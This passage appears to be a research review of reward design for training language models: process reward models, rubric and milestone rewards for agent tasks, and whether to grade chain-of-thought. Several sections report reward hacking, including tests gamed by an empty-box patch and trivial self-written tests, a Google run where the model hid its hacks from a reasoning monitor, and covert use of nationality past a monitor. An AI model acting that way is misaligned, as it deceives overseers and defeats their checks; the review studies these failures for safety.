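A PRM can also influence training without contributing to the reward. *Recycling Failures* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used one to find the most promising failed rollout in each group and the point where it went wrong. DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, then rewrote the solution from that point. The repaired solution joined the group, and an answer check determined its reward. If the PRM misplaces the error, the repair may fail or discard some good steps, but the policy can't earn reward just by writing text that the PRM scores highly.

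Ren and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and reported that the policy's solutions were 13.5% more diverse than with GRPO. The best average accuracy on mathematics was 46.6%. Some of the benefit probably came from DeepSeek-R1, since the policy also learned to imitate its corrections. The results therefore support using PRMs to locate errors when a stronger model is available to fix them, but are weaker evidence of what the PRM contributes on its own.

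The simplest way to guide sampling is to use a PRM to pick among finished solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues used their two PRMs to pick the best of 8 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Average accuracy was 60.0% with the human-labelled PRM and 60.1% with the unsupervised one, even though the same two PRMs had led to very different results as rewards. An ordinary policy rarely produces an empty answer, so a PRM that overrates empty answers can still pick good solutions, but training with that PRM makes empty answers common. Good performance at picking solutions is therefore weak evidence that a PRM will work as a reward.

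### How far the small experiments reach

All the positive results above come from policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, while R1-Zero started from a model with 671 billion. R1-Zero also trained on far more rollouts, about 5.3 million compared with 256,000 in PURE's runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. PURE's policy began to exploit its PRM after about 140,000 rollouts, so DeepSeek's concern about large-scale training remains plausible, at least for a PRM used alone.

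PRMs have improved since DeepSeek rejected them. The training experiments above used PRMs that output a number for each step, and most of those PRMs found errors much less reliably than the best reasoning judges of 2026. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a judge that reasons before scoring could recognise an empty or repetitive answer. Running such a judge on every rollout would take more compute, however.

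Shihab and colleagues cite a larger model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, as an example of the trend towards more detailed feedback. This 30-billion-parameter model from 2026 performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. But its developers combined reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns from other models, so its performance doesn't isolate the effect of step rewards.

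## How are long agent tasks graded along the way?

An agent fixing a software bug may run commands, read files and edit code for fifty turns before it submits anything. A single reward at the end works poorly for such tasks because the agent rarely succeeds early in training, and when it does, every action gets the same credit, including the useless ones.

In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted how often Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, succeeded at several kinds of long task early in training. It failed in 96.5% of attempts, and 85.6% of the groups of attempts that GRPO compares contained no success, so GRPO could learn nothing from them. If the successes had been spread randomly over groups of eight, only about 75% of groups would have had none, so the successes probably came from the easier tasks. Still, human annotators and a language model judge found that 72.2%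 of the actions in failed attempts carried useful information, such as a valid operation or measurable progress.

### One software task graded four ways

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. In one of them, the plotting library Matplotlib crashes when a user saves a figure containing a small inset plot with a tight border. The code that positions the inset needs an object called a renderer but doesn't receive one. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal et al., 2026) describes a patch by Qwen3-32B that stops the crash by returning a box of zero size. The patch passes every test but doesn't fix the underlying problem.

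Suppose an agent reaches this patch in four turns of equal length. Here is how four kinds of intermediate reward might treat them, with invented scores:

| Turn | Milestone bonus | Rubric for the whole attempt | Criteria assigned to turns | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the user's script and sees the crash | +0.1 | −1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| Reads the positioning code | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0.7 |
| Returns an empty box | 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.4 |
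| Runs the script again without a crash | +0.1 | −1 | 0 | 0.6 |

The two rubric columns give advantages, assuming the attempt scored one standard deviation below its group's average. The other two give scores for each turn.

### Milestones checked by a program

A milestone is an intermediate condition that a program can check. In the Matplotlib task, the program checks that the reported error appears in the first run's output and not in the last. This check is exact and takes little compute, but it gives the empty box the same bonus as a proper repair.

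In TRCA, a language model writes the grading conditions once for each type of task, before training starts. The training code then checks every turn against them without calling a judge. It gives credit when a turn reveals relevant information or completes a required operation, and subtracts credit for an invalid action. A turn earns one part of this reward whenever it meets a condition, and the other part, which has 80% of the weight, only the first time that condition is met. The final outcome also counts.

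Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text world of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. GiGPO is the most informative comparison, because it also compares turns taken in similar situations but has no milestones. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs:

| Policy | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% |
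| | GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% |
| | TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| | GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| | TRCA | 94.5% | 83.8% |

Another method, GraphGPO, assigns credit to each turn based on how it connects to successful attempts. It reached 91.7% on ALFWorld with the smaller model, so milestones made no clear difference there. On WebShop, TRCA scored about three points higher than GraphGPO with both models.

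### Rubrics for the whole attempt

Raghavendra and colleagues have an agent explore the code repository before it writes a rubric. The rubric's criteria cover the scope of the edit, the requirements in the problem description, the integrity of the project (for example, no weakened tests) and the program's behaviour. A judge then reads the finished patch and gives a verdict on each criterion without running any code.

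An invented rubric for the Matplotlib task gives 3 points for stopping the crash, 3 for keeping the inset in its true position, 2 for changing only the positioning code and 1 for leaving the existing tests alone. The empty box fails the position criterion and scores 6/9, or 0.67. The rubric penalizes the fault that the tests miss, but its single score applies equally to all four turns.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested such rubrics by using them to pick one of 16 patches for each benchmark task. With patches from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, the chosen patch solved 54.2% of tasks, compared with 39.6% for random choice, 49.0% for tests written by an agent, and 50.2% for a judge with no rubric. With patches from Qwen3-32B, the rubrics reached 40.6% and the best alternative 37.1%. Rubrics written without access to the repository did 1.4 points worse on the first model's patches and 4.0 points worse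 on the second's. Nobody trained a policy on these rubrics, so the results don't show how well the rubrics would resist exploitation.

Detailed criteria can also produce differences in reward where a yes-or-no check produces ties. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had experts grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, checked the resulting scores against expert grades, and combined them with an automatic measure of the search results. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a yes-or-no reward ties all *G* attempts in a group with probability

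p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each of eight attempts has a 10% chance of success, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail. When Bansal and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, the yes-or-no reward varied within only 6.5% of groups of attempts. The combined reward varied within 44%, so more than half the groups were still tied. Recall@3, which measures how well the top three search results cover the answer, improved by up to 6%. This is indirect evidence about long tasks, because the policy takes only one action, writing a query.

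### Criteria assigned to the step that met them

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a shared reward misdirects credit in mathematics. In 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with correct answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were right.

In the SRaR method, the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and names the step it applies to. The training code adds up the credit for each step, compares it with the credit for the same-numbered step in other rollouts, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage from the answer check. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 72.5%, compared with 69.0% when the rubric gave one score per solution. Training with one score per solution also raised the number of self-correcting phrases per response on AIME 2025 from 0.9 to 25.4. With SRaR,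 the number was 14.8, and the share of responses that went round in loops was 26.5% instead of 48.1%.

SRaR also did best on three of four programming benchmarks, but Xie and colleagues did not test it on long agent tasks. Comparing steps by number makes sense for solutions that average three or four steps, but turn 37 of one debugging session may have nothing in common with turn 37 of another.

Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *DRACO*, avoid this comparison. Like DR Tulu, their method writes new criteria from the policy's own attempts, and it drops any criterion that the whole group meets. The judge cites the turns responsible for each verdict, and the method redistributes the attempt's advantage *A* among them:

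a_j = A · N · w_j / (n_j · sum of all w)

Here n_j is the number of tokens in turn *j*, and *N* is the total over all turns. In an above-average attempt, w_j is the share of passed criteria among those that cite turn *j*, and in a below-average attempt, it is the share of failed criteria. A turn that no criterion cites gets the average.

In the Matplotlib example, suppose every attempt leaves the tests alone, so the criterion about the tests drops out. The other three criteria all cite the edit, and one of them fails, so the edit gets a weight of 1/3. The criterion about the crash also cites the final run and passes, so the final run gets a weight of 0. The two uncited turns get 1/6 each. With A = −1, the formula gives the −1, −1, −2 and 0 in the table. These add up to −4, the same total that GRPO would spread evenly across the four turns.

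Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps. The rubric rewards never used the benchmark's unit tests.

| Training reward | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 69.4% |
| Random numbers | 74.0% |
| Unit tests | 80.0% |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1% |
| Fixed rubric, criteria assigned to turns | 81.9% |
| New criteria for each task | 82.1% |
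| New criteria, assigned to turns | 85.3% |

Assigning criteria to turns added 3.2 points when the criteria were specific to the task, and 0.8 when they were not. On a harder set of tasks with unfamiliar apps, the full method reached 61.5%, barely above the fixed rubric's 60.5%. Gandhi and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between training runs, or check that the judge cited the right turns. Random rewards also improved on the base model, so some of the improvement did not come from the criteria.

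### Learned scores

A trained model can score turns without a rubric for each task, but it needs examples labelled with their outcomes, and everyday software work supplies few. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 152,000 segments of real use, each running from a user's request until the agent signalled that it had finished. They could tell how much of the agent's code survived in the final version for only 4% of the segments.

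The model o3 labelled every segment for 24 behavioural features, called Critic Rubrics, such as misunderstanding the request, testing too little and frustrating the user. A four-billion-parameter critic then learned to predict both these features and whether the code survived. When choosing among eight attempts at a task, the critic picked a successful one for 73.8% of tasks, compared with 63.6% for a critic trained without the features and 57.9% for random choice. These figures cover only the 148 benchmark tasks that had both successful and failed attempts. Taking the first attempt that the critic scored above 0.5 worked about as well and needed 1.35 attempts on average rather than eight.

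A critic trained only on benchmark tasks did no better than chance at predicting which code would survive in real projects. Wang and colleagues did not use their critic as a reward, but they did use it to select examples for fine-tuning. The number of solved benchmark tasks rose from 233 to 239 out of 500, which could be due to chance. Their critic gives one score per segment, so crediting single turns would require a process reward model or a critic trained on shorter segments.

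### Using scores only to decide where to sample

*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores to decide which attempts to branch and which to stop. Its method, PATR, starts four attempts at a software task and scores the unfinished ones every 13 turns. It splits each of the two most promising into two continuations, and stops any attempt that scores far below the median or repeats one action six times. GRPO then trains the model on all the attempts, using only the final outcome as the reward.

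Splitting also assigns credit more precisely. When one continuation succeeds and the other fails, the turns they share receive both a positive and a negative advantage, which partly cancel, while the turns after the split keep their full advantage.

| Training method for Qwen3-4B | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GRPO with separate attempts | 22.2% |
| Splitting at random | 24.8% |
| Splitting guided by a judge | 26.0% |
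| Splitting guided by a PRM | 27.2% |

About half of the five-point gain came from splitting alone. Other settings for how often and how widely to split gave between 22.0% and 26.6% on the same benchmark, so the 27.2% probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

As in *Recycling Failures*, the policy can't exploit the scorer directly. But the attempts no longer represent what the policy would ordinarily do, and it still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. The scorer can also affect the reward indirectly, because an attempt it wrongly cuts off counts as a failure. Faults in the outcome check also remain, so in the Matplotlib task the empty box and a proper repair would receive the same reward.

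### Typical failures and safeguards

If an agent earned the milestone reward every time it reproduced the Matplotlib crash, it could keep rerunning the script until it ran out of turns. Giving the reward only once removes this incentive, and keeping the total of all bonuses below the reward for success gives the agent a reason to finish, although neither precaution meets the conditions of the shaping theorem. Giving rewards only once can also lower the success rate. When Zhang and colleagues removed the repeatable part of TRCA's reward, success on ALFWorld fell from 92.0% to 88.3%.

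Bonuses help most where success is otherwise very rare. In Wang and colleagues' *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, bonuses raised success from 2.3% to 97.6% on a grid-world game that requires fetching a key and opening a door. On an easier grid-world game about avoiding lava, small agents succeeded 64.4% of the time without bonuses and 38.2% with bonuses that a language model wrote in one attempt. Correcting the bonuses after short test runs raised success to only 54.4%.

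Training may encourage longer attempts when extra turns can earn extra credit. DRACO limits this by scoring the proportion of applicable criteria that pass and by making a turn's share of the credit independent of the turn's length. Its policy averaged 14.7 turns on AppWorld, down from 18.7 before training, while the policy trained on unit tests averaged 17.4.

Criteria can also rule out a valid but unusual solution. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) told their rubric writer to include only criteria that any correct patch could meet. They then compared rubric scores with test results for 7,291 patches. The instruction didn't fully solve the problem. Passing patches that resembled the project's own fix outscored failing ones 87% of the time, but passing patches written differently did so only 76% of the time.

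A developer can look for overly narrow criteria by grading known good solutions before training. Under Gerek and colleagues' rubrics, 47 of the 500 official fixes earned less than half the available points, though a grading mistake or a flaw in the fix could also explain a low score. DRACO's judge can mark a criterion "not applicable", so an agent doesn't lose points for skipping a step it never needed. Milestones should check the state of the software rather than the commands that produced it. Tests can also be too narrow. Gerek and colleagues cite an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench tasks, which found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them.

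### A new environment or a new rubric

Running tests requires a working installation of each project, with the right dependencies, and tests that cover the change. Grading with rubrics avoids this setup. Gerek and colleagues' rubrics cost about $0.25 per task to write and half a cent per patch to apply, so 2,000 tasks with eight patches each would cost about $500 for writing and $80 for grading. Rubrics save less in reinforcement learning than in evaluation, because the agent still needs an environment to run its commands in.

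Grading whole attempts costs more than grading patches. DRACO's judge cost $1,607 for about 9,600 attempts, or 17 cents each, including writing the criteria. Using the policy as its own judge cut the cost to $316 but lowered the AppWorld result from 85.3% to 81.1%.

Most of the work in using milestones comes before training. Checking them takes almost no computation, but someone has to give the program access to the relevant facts, such as which page a shopping agent is on or which product it has selected. In the grid-world games, a language model wrote the bonus code in one to four calls, but it often misunderstood the interface. The test runs needed to find these mistakes increased the number of training episodes by up to 50%.

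## Should the reward judge the model's written reasoning?

A reasoning model first writes its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, in which it tries out ideas, checks them and drops some. It then writes the answer or solution for the user. Most of the step scores described so far are for the solution. Grading the reasoning is more contentious because developers read it to find out what the model is doing, for example whether it fixed a bug or only got the tests to pass. If the reward depends on the content of the reasoning, the reasoning may become less informative.

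A reward that checks only the answer still trains the reasoning, because it reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct answer. But if the judge sees only the answer, the policy gets no extra reward for making its reasoning look better.

### The case for grading it

Checking only the final answer misses bad reasoning that reaches a correct answer. Chen and colleagues call this "spurious reasoning" and describe it as the motive for process-level rubrics. Mang and colleagues tested a remedy in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each maths problem. The rubrics targeted six types of faulty reasoning that the team had identified, and their criteria could be met by any valid method. A four-billion-parameter reward model then used the rubric to score each solution from 0 to 10.

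They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, once with this score as the reward and once with an answer check. They then counted the AIME 2024 problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and sound reasoning. The share was 26.7% with the answer check and 62.6% with the rubric score. The table shows how often each of four faults appeared behind correct answers:

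| Fault | Answer check | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle steps | 175 | 50 |
| Conditions left unchecked, such as dividing by a possible zero | 232 | 113 |
| Unproven assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that don't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Mang and colleagues attribute the increase in harmless errors to longer derivations, which leave more room for small slips.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores that trained the reward model, and judged whether the final solutions were sound. Its judgements agreed well with those of human experts (an F1 of 0.90) and did not favour the rubric-trained policy. But there was no run in which Gemini scored solutions without a rubric, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from Gemini. The reward model also gave a 10 to some solutions with faulty reasoning, which made up 17.6% of all the solutions it scored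 that highly. Because the policy wrote its working as part of the solution, the experiment is better evidence for grading solutions than for grading the reasoning that precedes them.

A second argument is that reasoning approved step by step may be easier for people to follow. Lightman and colleagues made this case for process supervision in 2023, and Zheng and colleagues, in their survey, credit the human step labels from that work with more interpretable reasoning. But Lightman and colleagues didn't train a policy with those labels, so they didn't test whether the policy would write more readable reasoning. Readable reasoning can also omit what determined the answer.

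In *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) graded the chain of thought directly. In their method, RLCER, the policy also writes the criteria, such as avoiding tangents, and a separate judge applies them. A criterion counts only if some rollouts meet it and others don't, and if the correlation between meeting it and answering correctly is above 0.2. The reasoning score, between 0 and 1, is added to an outcome reward of 1 for a correct answer or −1 for a wrong one. A wrong answer therefore earns at most 0 and a correct one at least 1, whatever the reasoning score.

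A seven-billion-parameter model trained this way did better on three maths datasets than one trained on answer checks alone. Sheng and colleagues report that the criteria also worked as the only reward, although their method uses the correct answers to decide which criteria count.

That filter limits what RLCER can do about spurious reasoning, because the method rewards reasoning that tends to precede correct answers, which isn't always sound. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and the criterion is that every step follows from the previous one. If two correct rollouts and two wrong ones meet it, the criterion's correlation with correctness is zero. RLCER then discards it, even though it would have caught the two rollouts that reached correct answers through faulty steps.

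### Google's accidental penalty

The main argument against grading the reasoning is that the policy may stop mentioning a fault without correcting it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which this happened. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacks to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The run was small and not part of any production model.

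| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded from the 61% drop that the penalty was working. The drop would look the same whether the model had stopped taking shortcuts or had stopped mentioning them. The solutions showed that hacking had increased. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46.

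On the same assumption, the number of hacks that the reasoning mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. That drop of about 10% is far smaller than 61%, so the model probably also used fewer of these terms when it still mentioned a hack. Counting terms therefore exaggerated even the drop in how many hacks the model disclosed.

Penalizing the model for discussing a shortcut gives it an incentive to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning. Suppose a shortcut always earns 1, an honest attempt succeeds 30% of the time and so averages 0.3, and the penalty for discussing a shortcut is 0.5. A shortcut then earns 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Raising the penalty to 0.8 reduces the reward for a mentioned shortcut to 0.2, less than an honest attempt averages, but an unmentioned shortcut still earns the most. The model can learn to omit the shortcut without intending to deceive, because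 rollouts vary and GRPO reinforces the ones that happen to take the shortcut without mentioning it.

In a comparable Google run, the scoring process no longer had access to the thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the other. It is less clear whether the penalty also caused the increase in hacking, since policies often hack more as training goes on. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model, but earlier research found the same tendency when the reward penalised what a model wrote in its reasoning.

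Developers can still read the reasoning. If it shows that a model is exploiting a faulty test, they can repair the test. The shortcut then stops earning reward, whether or not the model mentions it.

### Approval instead of later outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a different way to reward intermediate steps. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, and the researchers developed it at Google DeepMind. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow. MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how useful the step will be:

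ordinary credit for step i = r_i + r_{i+1} + … + r_T

MONA credit for step i = r_i + approval_i

The overseer can look ahead when giving approval, but must not wait to see how things turn out.

In one experiment, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the task they covered. The reward for the code depended on the share of the tests it passed. Here is how the two methods would credit the test-writing step, with invented scores:

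| | Thorough tests | Very simple tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reward for the code | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary credit for writing the tests | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| MONA credit for writing the tests | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours the simple tests because they make the next step easier. In the experiment, it led the model to write correct but trivial tests, and the model's code then did badly on a separate set of high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA had the same rewards and earned less in total, but wrote better code. MONA removed the incentive to use one step to make a later step's reward easier to earn, so nobody had to notice that the tests were too simple.

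A second experiment bears more directly on written reasoning. The model summarised a loan application, then used only that summary to decide whether to approve the loan. A monitor read the summary and penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

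With both methods, the monitor almost never found anything to penalise. To test whether nationality still affected decisions, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The change had no effect on the MONA model, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

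This experiment shows that a text can pass a monitor and still carry forbidden information, but it doesn't show that the penalty is the reason. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus. The ordinarily trained model still used nationality without mentioning it. The researchers think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training. Google's later comparison is better evidence about the penalty's effect.

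### What MONA costs and assumes

A model trained with MONA learns a long-term strategy only if the overseer can see why each step is useful. This excludes both harmful and good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. A model trained with MONA would probably not have learned that move.

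MONA could have a serious drawback for a reasoning model. If the reasoning counts as one step and the answer as the next, a correct answer no longer reinforces the reasoning that led to it. R1-Zero's improvement depended on that reinforcement. The overseer would instead have to recognise promising reasoning without knowing whether it reached the correct answer.

The overseer's estimates don't have to be perfect. In a small grid game where the agent could interfere with the sensor that measured its reward, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval and varied how many steps ahead the training looked. With noisier approval, training had to look further ahead for the agent to do the task well, but looking too far ahead led the agent to tamper with the sensor. Even with a lot of noise, the agent did the task properly over a range of intermediate settings.

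Approval must be independent of real outcomes, so it can't come from step labels based on sampled continuations, such as Math-Shepherd's. Farquhar and colleagues tried a similar approach in the loan task. They had a frozen model make the decision and used the result as the approval. The policy's decisions soon depended on nationality again, because its summaries could influence the frozen model.

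The overseer must also be able to judge each step on its own, since MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. A model can still flatter a user in a single reply, or write code that returns the expected test results without solving the task. It also has an incentive to make a step look more useful to the overseer than it is. Shorter steps are easier to check, but they make the model more dependent on the overseer's foresight.

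Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking. They advised more monitoring first. But they warned against combining a monitor-based reward with ordinary credit for later outcomes unless the developer can tolerate reasoning that the monitor can't read.

### What developers say they do

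Google's stated policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa present the accidental run as an example of why. DeepSeek didn't use a learned model to judge R1-Zero's reasoning. According to Sheng and colleagues, training with verifiable rewards rarely rewards the chain of thought directly, mainly because doing so is difficult in practice. They try to overcome those difficulties in their own work, partly done at ByteDance, so not every developer rules out judging the reasoning. However, theirs is a research method and doesn't show how ByteDance trains its products.

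Keeping the reasoning out of the reward doesn't guarantee that it stays informative. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models control what they write in their chain of thought. Developers didn't know this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

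## Do the results carry over to other tasks?

A policy trained with rubrics may score higher only on similar rubrics. To find out how far an improvement extends, researchers can test the policy on an exam with fixed answers, on another subject, or with a different judge. They can also test the grader itself, such as a judge or a rubric writer, on material it was not trained on. Success on one of these tests doesn't imply success on the others, because a policy can do better on a science exam and still get worse at following instructions.

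### From rubrics to exams

The most common exam is GPQA-Diamond, a science test with 198 questions. Gunjal and colleagues found a relative gain of up to 7% on it over training with a judge's direct scores. They averaged ten runs, each with the answer options in a different order. Their error bars cover the variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from having only 198 questions. They also chose their science prompts to match the exam's categories, so the exam differed from training more in format than in subject.

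Xie and colleagues trained a policy on science rubrics, using a 1.7-billion-parameter probe as the judge, and then gave the policy the same exam. Its accuracy, averaged over four answer orders, rose from 33.5% (± 2.3 points) to 38.8% (± 3.7 points), or about ten more correct answers.

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports the largest exam gains. They used a language model to turn about 100,000 scientific and technical documents into questions with rubrics. During training, the judge had the source passage, while the policy had only the question. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, improved from 26.1% to 71.7% of the available points on held-out rubrics. It also improved on four tests not drawn from the documents. GPQA Main is the larger set that includes GPQA-Diamond.

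| Test | Questions | Before | After | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 84.5% | 85.4% | 12 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5,000 | 50.1% | 52.9% | 141 |
| GPQA Main | 448 | 25.2% | 33.9% | 39 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 24.2% | 32.3% | 16 |

Bhattarai and colleagues suggest that scores rose most on GPQA, the science exam, because it resembles the training questions. But the MATH gain is about as statistically secure as the GPQA Main gain. Both are nearly three times their standard errors if we treat the answers before and after training as independent samples. The GPQA-Diamond gain is 1.8 times its standard error, and the GSM8K gain is less than one standard error. These calculations leave out variation between training runs, and there was only one run. The starting model also did no better on GPQA than random guessing among four options.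 It may have already known some of the science but failed to use it to choose the right answer.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares the methods more broadly, on seven benchmarks with three runs per method. Language models grade five of the benchmarks, which cover writing, dialogue, medical advice and research questions. The other two are sets of exam questions, GPQA-Diamond in science and MedQA in medicine. The researchers trained a separate policy for each subject, and tested the science policy on GPQA-Diamond and the medical policy on MedQA. The table shows changes in points from the untrained model. "Example answers" means supervised training on a rubric dataset's sample responses, without reinforcement learning.

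| Model | Training | Five judged benchmarks (average) | MedQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Example answers | +10.3 | −5.7 | −5.1 |
| | Weighted sum | +8.8 | −2.6 | +3.6 |
| | ProRubric | +10.3 | −0.1 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Example answers | +10.8 | −1.2 | −12.0 |
| | Weighted sum | +7.5 | −0.2 | +6.9 |
| | ProRubric | +9.9 | +0.8 | +7.1 |

When trained with the ordinary weighted sum, the smaller medical model gained 5.8 points on HealthBench but lost 2.6 on MedQA. ProRubric, which groups related criteria, avoided nearly all of that loss. For the smaller model, its average over all seven benchmarks was 1.3 points higher than the weighted sum's (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4). Results on single benchmarks varied much more between runs, and a 3.6-point change on GPQA-Diamond is only seven questions.

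IFEval uses programs to check whether a response follows precise instructions, such as avoiding commas. Rao and Callison-Burch trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 320 prompts with expert-written criteria for following complex instructions, then tested it on IFEval. Pass rates held steady or rose for eight of nine types of instruction, and punctuation improved the most, by 4.5 points. The overall gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.28), so it may be due to chance.

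### From one subject to another

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) trained models to write research plans, using goals and rubrics a language model extracted from published papers. The policy graded its own plans and had access to the rubric only while grading. According to the paper, the training also improved plans in fields other than the one a policy had trained on. Human experts confirmed the improvement for machine learning plans, while a panel of language models judged the plans for medicine and for new papers in eight other fields.

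Transfer from medical advice to general requests went less well than transfer between research plans in different fields, which have a lot in common. In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, the four-billion-parameter policy trained on physicians' fixed rubrics did worse than its base model on two general benchmarks. That comparison includes the effect of a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning, so the next table separates the two stages. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations scored from 1 to 10, and the FollowBench column shows the share of instructions that the policy followed in full.

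| Model | Stage | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base model | 7.82 | 6.82 | 47.8% |
| | After supervised stage | 7.50 | 6.44 | 38.8% |
| | After rubric training | 6.04 | 4.01 | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base model | 8.04 | 7.04 | 23.9% |
| | After supervised stage | 7.96 | 7.43 | 59.3% |
| | After rubric training | 7.25 | 6.63 | 58.3% |

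For the smaller model, more than half of the FollowBench loss came before any rubric was used. Rubric training caused most of the loss on MT-Bench, especially in the second turn, which might be because training on long medical answers does little to prepare a model for follow-up questions. The larger model lost less. Its base score on FollowBench is hard to interpret because it was half the smaller model's and more than doubled in the supervised stage. Comparing the final policy only with the base model would credit the rubrics with a 34-point gain, although the score fell by a point during rubric training. Each experiment had one run.

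One obvious way to help results carry over is to train on varied requests. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang and colleagues trained three small models on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested them on other general requests. With the paper's own rubrics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 27.8 to 47.1 on AlpacaEval, or from 29.1 to 38.5 when adjusted for length. It also gained 2.6 points on BiGGen-Bench, which grades a wide range of skills. Qwen3-4B, the strongest of the three before training, gained 3.8 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval and 2.1 on BiGGen-Bench. The test prompts were new, but the tasks were close to the training task. The judges were also closely related, since GPT-4.1-mini applied the rubrics in training and GPT-4.1 graded the tests.

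### From one judge to another

If a policy has learned what one particular judge rewards, its scores should improve less under another judge. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795 when graded by Gemini 3 Flash, the judge used in training. The researchers had used those same prompts to pick the best of ten checkpoints, which makes the gain look larger. When GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated responses from the models before and after training, the gain was 0.023, with a p-value of 0.24. The new judge may have been stricter, or the new responses may have differed by chance, and 81 prompts are too few to distinguish these explanations.

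*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows that two judges disagreed more after training. Before training, on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, a judge from the same family as the training judge passed the answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it. After training with the weighted sum, this happened on nearly half. A developer who evaluated with a model from the training judge's family would have missed much of the decline.

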